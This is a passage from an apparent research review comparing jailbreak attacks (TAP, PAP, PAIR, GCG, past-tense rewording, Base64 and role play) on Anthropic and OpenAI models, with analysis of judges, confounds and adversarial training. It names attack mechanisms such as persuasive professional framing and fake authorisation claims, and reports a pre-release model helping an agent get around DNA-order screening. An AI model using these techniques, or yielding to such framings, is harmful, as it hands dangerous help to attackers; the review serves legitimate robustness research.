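Newer models were not reliably more robust. With TAP and PAP combined, the attack success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Fable 5 was the most robust regardless of how many judges had to agree. The order of the other two depended on the number of votes required, and Opus 4.8 was the least robust if one or two were enough. Under TAP alone, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 differed by about 0.2 percentage points, well within sampling error.

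The models also failed on different kinds of request. The table shows six of the ten categories, with the TAP rate first and the PAP rate second, in percent.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 11.4 / 7.0 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 1.2 |
| Child safety | 18.6 / 2.9 | 10.2 / 0.1 | 5.5 / 4.6 |
| Criminal and economic | 11.5 / 4.9 | 2.9 / 0.5 | 11.3 / 15.7 |
| Ethical and social | 8.0 / 2.9 | 8.2 / 0.6 | 13.9 / 11.3 |
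| Advice and influence on decisions | 5.0 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 0.6 | 10.9 / 8.2 |
| Information and politics | 5.4 / 1.5 | 7.3 / 0.4 | 9.7 / 4.7 |

Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical and operational requests. With both attacks combined, its failure rate was 26.7% for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for developing exploits, where neither Fable model had any confirmed failures. Better refusal training or the Fable models' cybersecurity filters could explain the difference.

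Filters on biology and cybersecurity are less likely to explain the weaknesses of Fable 5.1, which are mostly in other subjects. Attacks on it succeeded 45.6% of the time on requests about psychological manipulation and 31.7% on white-collar crime. Franco suggests that requests on these subjects can plausibly be framed as professional work, such as a researcher studying coercion or a compliance team modelling fraud. Fable 5's clearest weakness was misinformation, where its rate of 21.7% was the highest of the three models. These are the extremes among 55 subcategories, some with as few as 28 requests, so the highest rates probably overstate the real ones slightly.

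Fable 5 had the fewest confirmed failures in eight of the ten categories. The study's text puts the number at nine, but its counts show 37 failures for Opus 4.8 and 41 for Fable 5 on information and politics. On child safety, the combined total of confirmed successes for TAP and PAP hardly changed, from 77 on Fable 5 to 75 on Fable 5.1. TAP's successes fell from 76 to 41, which Franco takes as evidence that targeted fixes work, but PAP's rose from 1 to 34 on the same requests. Anthropic's changes seem to have made the model harder to jailbreak by search on these requests, but easier to jailbreak with a single persuasive prompt.

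### The change of attacker

Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of Qwen3-32B, but the attacker used on Fable 5.1 some months later was a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. The rise in PAP's success from 0.42% to 7.63% could therefore reflect a weaker target, a better attacker, or both. The change of attacker is a serious confound, because Panfilov and colleagues showed in 2025 that the attacker's ability can strongly affect success.

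Franco argues that a better attacker can't explain all of the change. It should help about equally in every attack family, but the PAP rate rose eighteenfold and the TAP rate less than twofold. It also shouldn't make any requests harder to break, yet child safety requests became harder to break with TAP. The two attackers are also similar in size and come from the same model family.

The argument from equal help is not very convincing. PAP depends on a single prompt, while TAP can make up for weak writing with more tries, so a better writer might improve PAP most. The study's discussion of limits also says the TAP gap between the two Fable models is exactly zero once empty replies are excluded, although its tables give 9.7% and 12.1%. The child-safety result is better evidence, but it covers only one category, and the TAP runs on Fable 5.1 also differed in how attempts were scored. The new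 attacker scored its own, whereas a separate model did the scoring in the earlier round. Franco accepts that only the direction of the change is defensible, not its size. Nobody has yet run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the matter.

There is also no success rate for the plain requests. This matters less for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because H4RM3L's readable templates almost always failed on them, which suggests that both models would have refused almost all of the plain requests too. H4RM3L never ran on Fable 5.1, so some of PAP's successes on that model may be requests it would have answered without any persuasion. In that case, the model is more permissive in general and not only more open to framing.

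The PAIR results are the least complete. They cover 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. A software fault cut short the Fable 5 run, and Franco abandoned the run on Fable 5.1 because of its cost. Franco calls the 4.70% rate for Fable 5 a lower bound, but that is true only of the number of successes, since the missing subcategories could have raised or lowered the rate. Because all three targets come from Anthropic, the study can't show whether persuasion also distinguishes between other companies' models.

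### Developers' tests of the model alone

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 point in the same direction as the Italian study's. The harmful-request tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used Mythos 5.1, so they come close to testing the model alone. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it rarely refused harmless ones. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. By contrast, Anthropic's safety evaluations had found Opus 5, an earlier 2026 model, comparable to Opus 4.8.

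Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Pretending to be an authorised tester is a typical persuasive frame, so this finding supports the PAP result, although the Italian study did not test Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when Anthropic added the safety instructions used on claude.ai, so people who use the model there may meet fewer failures than the Italian rates suggest.

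OpenAI reports a large improvement in jailbreak resistance from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the model without its production classifiers. The company says Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. It credits new training techniques for robustness. A persistent attacker could still succeed, because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%.

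The system card's comparison with older models uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI built the set with attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that those earlier models were bound to do badly on it. A new model can look better simply because nobody selected the prompts against it, much as TAP prompts that worked on Vicuna often failed on other models.

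However, the same evaluation tests generalisation more directly than most developers' figures do. Half of the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and GPT-6 Astra had high refusal rates on the set. In a second test, attackers talked to the model over several turns and adjusted their strategy to its answers. With $n$ attempts allowed, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, although OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from those it had used.

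OpenAI calls this promising evidence that robustness generalises. The improvement is probably real, since a model that had only memorised the training attacks should gain little against new ones. It is unclear how new the attacks were, because both sets came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and attackers with different strategies can use similar wording. In separate tests on requests based on real use, again without filters, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, so the improvement does not seem to come from refusing more requests of every kind.

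The gain did not fully carry over to the next release. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out in November, and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. He thinks this only partly solved the problem. So robustness fell between successive releases at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic, and a change of outside attacker can't explain the drop at OpenAI.

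### Tests with the filters on

Figures for the filtered products do not measure the model's own refusals alone, because a filter can stop a harmful exchange even if the model would have complied. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity cybersecurity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 with its safeguards. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks or jailbreaks on other subjects, such as the manipulation and fraud requests on which the Italian study found the model weakest.

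The classifiers achieve some of their protection by blocking a safety margin of benign and low-risk requests near the boundary, and Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Developers can also use a filter to block a particular jailbreak quickly. Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier in Fable 5 then blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This is a very good result against one known attack, but it gives little idea of how well the classifier would block a different attack, and no idea of how the model would respond without the classifier.

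An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that filters can hide how rarely a model itself refuses. In October 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio received several versions of the model before release, some with OpenAI's biology classifiers and some without. In one of SecureBio's benchmarks, the model acts as an agent and must try to get around the screening of DNA orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the first version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which could still teach a user methods that work on the dangerous one.

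With production safeguards on, every version blocked 100% of the requests, so a test of the product alone would have missed the failure. After SecureBio reported the failure, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The benchmark covers a single narrow task and does not test rewording. But the model's own refusals still matter when classifiers are in place, because an attacker may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

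Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the successors to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. The earlier rates varied so much between Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 that they do not reliably predict how the new model will respond to a reworded request.

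## Whether the comparison between attack types is fair

Studies of meaningless strings and studies of rewording often differ in whether they report success per attempt or per seed, which judge they use, and what the attacker knows about the target. Each of these differences can change which kind of attack looks stronger.

### The number of tries

For 89% of the seeds, at least one question built from answers worked on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the same set of replies, an average of only 36 of the roughly 1,000 questions per seed worked, so GPT-4o handled about 96% of them safely.

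If every try has the same independent chance $p$ of success, at least one of $n$ tries succeeds with probability

$$S_n = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If every seed had the same $p = 0.036$, the chance that at least one of $n = 1{,}000$ questions works would be practically 100% for each seed, but no question worked for 11% of the seeds. The number of working questions would also vary little between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 6, whereas Addepalli and colleagues report a standard deviation of 43.

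A shared $p$ does not fit the past-tense results on GPT-4o either. If every request had a 57% chance of success on each try, nearly 100% would succeed within 20 tries, but only 88% did.

To allow for requests that differ in how vulnerable they are, let $p$ vary between them and average the chance of failure:

$$S_n = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right] = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

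The last step assumes that $p$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1, and $B$ is the beta function. Values of about $\alpha = 0.43$ and $\beta = 0.33$ reproduce both the 57% and the 88%. With these values, about a fifth of the requests have less than a 10% chance per try and nearly a third have more than 90%. Two numbers can't confirm the shape of a curve, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that similar distributions fit the results of repeated attacks on 159 HarmBench prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every try failed fell exponentially with more tries, as the simple formula predicts. The average over prompts improved more slowly because the hardest prompts remained.

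The simple formula does hold if the attacker picks a new request at random for every try. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this case from repeated tries at one request. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer would almost certainly get one from GPT-4o within 20 past-tense questions, but an attacker who needs a particular answer may never get it this way.

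### Plain repetition as a baseline

More tries can raise the success rate even if the attacker changes nothing else. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which GCG had a 31% success rate and a method that only varies the sampling settings had 89%. GCG got one reply per request, while the other method could pick the best of 392. With 392 replies, a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed about 98% of the time.

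Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, which makes replies more random. They got replies judged harmful for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks, though the two studies used different judges. But they point out that many of the requests are harmless, including one for tips on using dating apps. It was therefore reasonable for the model to comply with some of the 83%.

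Repetition works much less well when requests are clearly harmful and models are better protected. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran 19 attacks on the 100 JailbreakBench requests and scored the results with one judge. They gave each group of attacks a fixed number of tries and its own baseline of unchanged requests. The figures below are percentages of requests.

| Model | Unchanged, 15 tries | GCG strings, 15 tries | Unchanged, 80 tries | PAP, 80 tries | TAP, 80 tries |
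|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 99 | 67 | 59 | 78 |
| Llama 3 | 22 | 40 | 27 | 94 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 15 | 11 | 41 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 17 |

On GPT-4o, both fluent attacks beat their baseline by at least 25 percentage points, while GCG strings beat theirs by 8 points, so the larger budget explains little of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model here from 2025, resisted PAP as well as GCG. TAP's lead over plain repetition was small for a test of 100 requests. On Vicuna, an older model with little safety training, PAP reached 70% and TAP 75%, while repeating the plain request reached 98%. Rewording a request can make it less effective if the model would have answered the original.

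### What the judge counts

The past-tense attack's success rate on GPT-4o is 88% with GPT-4 as judge, 73% with a string-matching rule and 65% with Llama-3 70B. The choice of judge can also change which model appears more vulnerable. With GPT-4 as judge, the attack succeeds more often on R2D2 than on GPT-4o (98% against 88%), but with Llama-3 70B it succeeds less often on R2D2 (56% against 65%).

In Franco's study of Anthropic's models, a panel of five judges reviewed the successes that an automatic scorer had flagged during the attacks. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of them, depending on the target and the attack. Calculated from these shares, the success rates for Opus 4.8 under the scorer alone would have been about 49% for PAIR and 16% for TAP. After the panel's votes, they were 7.7% for PAIR and 8.5% for TAP, so PAIR's apparent lead was an artefact of the scorer.

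The panel's members also disagreed, with Gemini 3.8 Flash classifying 20.0% of the flagged attempts as harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro 66.5%. For TAP and PAP combined, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one judge's vote is enough and 1.4% if all five must agree. The panel reviewed only attempts that the scorer had flagged, so it could remove false positives but not find successes the scorer had missed.

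*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six evaluators with human labels, using the same underlying model for the five that need one. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best. It agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 replies from several models and on 95.2% of 330 GPT-4o mini replies that were not outright refusals. It wrongly counted 5.8% of the unsuccessful attacks in the first set and 3.9% of those in the second as successes. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it reported. JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, because the same researchers created JADES and that set.

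The effect of such errors depends on the true success rate $a$. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is its false positive rate. If the true rate is 5%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 6% will report about 10%. Errors therefore matter most for well-protected models.

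Judge errors also add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 100, a seed that never gets a harmful answer still has an 18% chance of looking broken after 20 tries. On GPT-4o, 36 questions per 1,000 worked, a lower rate than even JADES's false positive rates, but those come from sets with many hard cases and don't carry over directly. Moreover, when Addepalli and colleagues sent each unchanged seed 100 times, their judge found a harmful reply for only 3% of the seeds. But nearly all the replies to the unchanged seeds were refusals, which are easier to judge than a harmless answer to a related question. Some of the 36 are probably errors, and we would need a human check to know how many.

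A judge that is fair across models can still be biased between attack types. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that meaningless suffixes may provoke confused replies that a judge misclassifies as compliance. With past-tense questions, a judge may instead count ordinary historical information as harmful. It is unclear which error is larger.

Reply length can also change the measured rate, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed it at 512 tokens in HarmBench. A later study by Luo and Han allows at least 2,048.

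### Factors that change together

The attacks differ in much more than whether their text has meaning.

| Attack | Knowledge of the target | Typical tries per request | What the target reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on the target itself | Weights, and the loss at each step | Hundreds of search steps, often one final reply | The seed and a meaningless string |
| GCG strings from another model | None | One or a few | The seed and a meaningless string |
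| PAIR and TAP | Its replies, usually with scores | Roughly 20 to 90 | Fluent text, often an invented scenario |
| Past-tense rewording | None | 20 | An ordinary question |
| Questions built from answers | None | About 1,000 | An ordinary question with new details |
| H4RM3L | None | 6 | Encodings, but also readable role play and article frames |

The effect of the type of text is hard to separate from the effect of access to weights and feedback. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports success rates on GPT-4 of 48% for PAIR and 4% for GCG. PAIR could adapt to GPT-4's replies, while GCG had to use strings from an open model. The gap therefore combines the effect of meaningless text with the effect of attacking without feedback from GPT-4.

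Attack types also count tries in different units. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) found that PAIR broke GPT-4.1 in fewer rounds than a suffix search and took this as a sign that stronger models resist incoherent tokens. But PAIR made many more parallel calls in each round. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for such tests, separates the compute used to find a prompt from the compute used to sample replies to it, because GCG uses nearly all its compute on the search while other attacks use theirs on sampling. Limiting attacks to the same number of replies can still affect them differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) limited two attacks to five replies per request. This cut one of them, a rewriting attack, from five separate searches to one, so it lost the chance to start afresh as well as the extra replies.

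Exposure to the seeds during training probably makes rewording attacks look stronger relative to GCG. A GCG prompt contains the seed word for word, so having learned to refuse that sentence helps a model against GCG but not against a paraphrase. Exposure may also change which of two fluent attacks works more often. Questions built from answers worked more often than paraphrases on GPT-4o, but on GPT-3.5 paraphrases worked more than twice as often as those questions (264 against 123 per 1,000).

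Naturalness can also be confounded with other factors. Franco's static obfuscation includes readable templates and no optimised strings, so its low success rate does not isolate the effect of meaningless text. PAP, which also works without feedback, did better on Opus 4.8, but this may be because it writes a new prompt for each request rather than because its prompts are readable.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

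A fair test would use new harmful requests that no developer could have trained on, and people would first confirm that each one is harmful. Researchers would send the attack versions of these requests to one model, with the same system prompt, temperature and reply length, and without outside filters. They would also send the unchanged requests the same number of times as a baseline.

A fair comparison would test both fluent and meaningless prompts with and without feedback from the target model. Without feedback, it could compare rewordings written in advance with strings built on another model. With feedback, showing both attackers only the text of the replies would be unfair to a token search, which learns almost nothing from repeated refusals. Both attackers could instead see the probability that the target assigns to a compliant opening. A rewriting attacker can use that number to choose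 between candidates, as GCG does.

The results should show success for every number of tries, both per prompt and per seed, and the amount of computing used. Human readers would check a sample of verdicts for each attack without seeing the attack prompt. They would also check that each rewording still asks for the same thing. Each attack would need to be run in several configurations, because *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that PAIR's best configuration failed on requests that its other configurations succeeded on.

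Even this test could not make the two kinds of change equally large, because there is no common scale for measuring how far a suffix of 20 random tokens and a change of tense are from the seed.

### The nearest existing tests

Three studies come close on open models, though most of their targets are from 2024 or earlier.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) gave all attacks the same 300 requests, judge and safety prompt. It also required every prompt to pass a perplexity filter that admitted 99.9% of ordinary text, and adapted each attack to that filter. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used 200 requests, one judge and ten steps per attack, repeated everything with ten random seeds and counted the computation used. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) used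 the same requests and judge for all attacks but allowed GCG 250 steps and PAIR 20. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Study | Target | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boreiko and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 24 | 2 |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 3 |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Vicuna 13B | 60 | 17 |
| Menon and Cheng | Vicuna 7B | 54 | 17 |
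| Menon and Cheng | Zephyr 7B | 53 | 60 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 97 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 36 | 98 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Qwen3 4B with safety training (SafeRL) | 67 | 75 |

The studies disagree about which attack is stronger, probably largely because their settings differ. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate is similar in both studies and close to the 56% reported in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, but that work reports 88% for PAIR. PAIR's success rate seems to depend far more on the attacker model, the number of conversations and the system prompt.

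Ten steps are also very few for GCG, which often runs for hundreds. But each GCG step tests 128 candidate strings, so it takes far more computation than a PAIR step. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate that GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR to succeed on half the requests against Qwen2.5 7B.

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that token search beats attacks written by language models, mainly because a random search called PRS had an average success rate of 82% under the filter. But PRS places its string inside a handwritten template, so the meaningless string can't account for all of that success. GCG averaged 24% and PAIR 13%.

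Menon and Cheng try to correct for unequal effort by scoring a success that took $K$ extra steps, out of a maximum of $N$, as $1-0.2(K/N)^2$. Their PAIR runs always used all 20 steps, so PAIR receives the maximum penalty on every model, exactly a fifth of its score, and the correction doesn't measure how soon PAIR could have succeeded. A single PAP prompt did about as well as PAIR on Vicuna and Zephyr. There is no baseline of plain requests, so this could mean that persuasion is efficient or that the models would have answered anyway.

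The two Qwen3 4B models are the most informative comparison because they differ mainly in safety training. Reinforcement learning on fluent adversarial prompts lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. R2D2, which was trained on GCG strings, showed the opposite pattern. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to a mismatch between the training prompts and GCG's strings. That would explain why resistance to GCG did not improve, but not why GCG's success rate rose so much. Still, the two cases suggest that no kind of attack is stronger in general, and that an attack's success depends heavily on which inputs the target model was trained on.

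## Explanation from the training data: what refusal examples cover

The opposite results for R2D2 and Qwen3 4B suggest that refusal training protects a model on inputs similar to its training examples and much less on others. But it is hard to say which inputs count as similar, since a past-tense question looks much closer to a refused request than a Base64 string does.

### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

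Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two causes, one of which is mismatched generalisation. It occurs because pre-training text is far more varied than safety training text, so a model learns abilities, such as reading Base64, that no refusal example covers.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker can write a prompt for which refusing would conflict with the first two aims. For example, if the prompt asks for a reply that opens with cheerful agreement, instruction training favours that opening, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows it. Wei and colleagues think the conflict is built into RLHF, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model also favours text the starting model would have written.

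If the cause is a mismatch between what the model understands and what its refusal data cover, an attack should work only on models that understand the input, and it should stop working once refusal data cover inputs of that kind. If the cause is competing objectives, success should depend on exactly what the added instruction requires, and more data or a larger model should not be enough to fix the problem.

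Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. Asking GPT-4 to open with an agreeable phrase worked on 22% of requests, while asking it to open with "Hello!" worked on 6%. Rules against using common refusal phrases worked on 25%, and the reversed rules worked on none. The differences are small, at five and eight requests, but both are in the direction that competing objectives predicts.

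The Base64 results broadly fit a mismatch between what a model can read and what its refusal training covers. The encoding worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% to Claude v1.3, but on only 3% to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that mostly could not read it. However, the 34% comes from a version that also asked for an encoded answer. Encoding only the request worked on 9% of requests to GPT-4, and encoding only the answer worked on 6%, so the unfamiliar input explains only part of the effect. Wei and colleagues infer that the first readable words of a reply help to steer a model towards refusing, and an encoded answer has no such words. Making a model begin its reply agreeably exploits the same weakness, so the two causes partly overlap.

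Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. It even refused a harmless control request placed in the same templates. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks still worked. These results support the explanation that refusal depends on which attacks the training data covers. They are also slight evidence against the claim that more data can't fix competing objectives, because role-play templates work largely by setting a model's objectives against each other.

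### How well the two causes explain later attacks

Encoded requests are still the jailbreaks that mismatched generalisation explains best. Wei and colleagues expected more capable models to have more gaps in their safety training, because each new ability needs safety training of its own. But in Franco's 2026 tests, a set of attacks that included Base64 and ciphers almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can evidently close the gaps they know about, though outsiders can't check whether Anthropic did so by adding encoded requests to the refusal data.

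Changes of tense are harder to classify. Competing objectives explain little, because a past-tense question carries no extra instruction that conflicts with refusing. Mismatched generalisation is more plausible, and would fit Andriushchenko and Flammarion's suggestion that refusal data contain fewer requests about the past than about the future. But the past tense is common, and OpenAI's o1 models often identified the harm in such requests before answering them. They seem to have applied an exception for history, which is sensible for most questions about the past.

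*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) splits a request into a task and the subject it is applied to. Designing a bicycle is safe, designing a bomb is not, and giving the history of bombs is safe, so the safety of a request depends on both parts. A past-tense rewording of a harmful request could get an answer because it keeps the subject but replaces the task with one that usually appears in harmless requests. On this reading, the training data do cover such questions, and they teach the model to answer them.

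Jain and colleagues used the scheme to build a test in which they knew exactly what the safety data contained. They trained small models on an artificial language, then taught them to give an empty answer to unsafe combinations of task and subject. Some task words never appeared in the safety data, although each had a synonym there with the same function. Attacks using the missing words still worked, so a gap in the examples is enough to cause failures even when the meaning is identical. Attacks that mixed a safe and an unsafe demand, to imitate competing objectives, succeeded between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time after DPO, depending on how the demands were mixed. The missing-word attack's success rate fell within that range. The artificial language is very different from English, and the result shows that a mismatch can cause jailbreaks, but not that it causes any particular one.

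Persuasion looks more like competing objectives, since the preamble leaves the request readable and adds a reason to help. If so, it should work best where a good reason is believable, which fits Fable 5.1's weakness on manipulation and white-collar crime. A mismatch could also contribute, since refusal data may contain few persuasive prompts. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on HarmBench requests also made Mistral 7B far more resistant to PAP. If that data contained only plain requests, a stronger general tendency to refuse can outweigh a persuasive frame without any training on persuasion.

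Both causes may contribute to the results in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies prompts that break off partway and leave the model to continue the text. Refusal tuning on three kinds of incomplete prompt made most of the other kinds more likely to succeed, so extra refusal examples can do harm outside the range they cover, not just fail to help. The study concludes that the model had learned surface patterns rather than the idea of a harmful continuation. The tuning also helped more on complete prompts than on the incomplete prompts it trained on, which the study attributes to a conflict between stopping abruptly and continuing a text coherently.

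The weakness of Wei and colleagues' account is that whenever a jailbreak works, one can say the safety data must not have covered it. A stricter version needs a definition of coverage that evidence could show to be wrong.

### Robust risk

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, offer such a definition, aimed at adversarial training in particular. Take a prompt $x$ and a harmful response $y$. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss that is high when the model is likely to give $y$. The trainer may add a perturbation $\delta$, chosen from an allowed set $\Delta$, to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. The robust loss is the worst that this can do:

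$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

Now let $\tilde q$ be the distribution of all prompt and response pairs in natural language whose response is harmful. What a developer would like to minimise is the population robust risk, the average of this loss over $\tilde q$. What the developer can minimise is the empirical robust risk, its average over a finite training set $\mathcal{D}$:

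$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\left[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\right], \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta).$$

Even the empirical risk is out of reach in practice, because no search is sure to find the worst perturbation. If $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{emp}}$ is the average loss that the search does find, the shortfall has two parts:

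$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} - \hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{emp}} = \underbrace{\left(\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}\right)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\left(\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}} - \hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{emp}}\right)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

The approximation error comes from requests missing from the training set, and the optimisation error comes from a weak search around the requests in it. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training for language models has focused on improving the search and neglected the missing requests.

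Suppose the training set contains a command to write a guide to the Moon hoax. The trainer nudges the vectors for those words until the model is about to comply, updates the weights so that it refuses, and repeats. It becomes very hard to get the model to comply with that command. A question about how people used to persuade readers of the hoax has different words in a different order and is probably a different length, and nothing in the procedure leads the search to such a question.

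Hu and colleagues effectively removed the limit on perturbation size in their own runs, so the search could in principle turn the Moon command into any other prompt with the same number of tokens. It doesn't, because it takes at most a few dozen steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and most of the vectors along the way correspond to no words. The two errors are therefore harder to separate than the formula suggests. A perfect search with no size limit would find every rewording of equal length, so some of what Hu and colleagues call missing data could equally count as a weak search.

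### Model-specific and data-specific prompts

The same distribution lets Hu and colleagues classify prompts without asking whether they mean anything. Let $\tilde q(x)$ be the probability that the prompt was $x$, given that the response was harmful. By Bayes' rule,

$$\tilde q(x) = \frac{q(x)\,\Pr(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{harmful})},$$

where $q(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in natural language. A data-specific prompt has a high $\tilde q(x)$: it is text that people do write, and harmful text tends to follow it. A model-specific prompt precedes harmful answers more often under one model, $\theta_1$, than it does in natural language, so that $\tilde q(x) < \tilde p_{\theta_1}(x)$. It works through a quirk of that model.

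A GCG string is model-specific because almost nobody would write it. Fluent prompts can also have a low $\tilde q(x)$. For example, an elaborate PAIR scenario is written in good English but may be nearly as rare as a GCG suffix. A short question that a curious person might ask is a better candidate for a data-specific prompt, and is close to what Addepalli and colleagues meant by natural content.

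Because language models learn from overlapping text, data-specific prompts should work on more models than model-specific prompts do. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports that GCG suffixes built on Llama 3 8B succeeded on 70% of requests to that model, 72% to Qwen2.5 7B and 29% to Phi 4 Mini. PAIR prompts developed against Llama 3 succeeded on 25% of requests to Llama 3, 66% to Qwen and 41% to Phi. PAIR's prompts worked better on the models they were not written for, as expected if the prompts are data-specific and those models are weaker targets. GCG's success on Qwen is less expected, because its suffixes are model-specific. Transfer seems to depend on both the kind of prompt and how well the target resists attacks in general.

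### Distributional Adversarial Training

To reduce the approximation error, Hu and colleagues generate data-specific prompts with a diffusion language model. A diffusion model learns to restore tokens removed from anywhere in a passage, rather than to predict tokens in order (Center for AI Safety, *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*). It can therefore fill in a missing prompt when given the response, which draws a sample from an approximation to $\tilde q(x\mid y)$.

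Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), starts from harmful responses to 100 HarmBench behaviours. For each one, the diffusion model writes 1,000 prompts, and the trainers keep the 16 that work best on the model they want to protect. They then apply the usual perturbations to these 1,600 prompts. With $y_{\text{ref}}$ as a refusal, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\ x\sim p^{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

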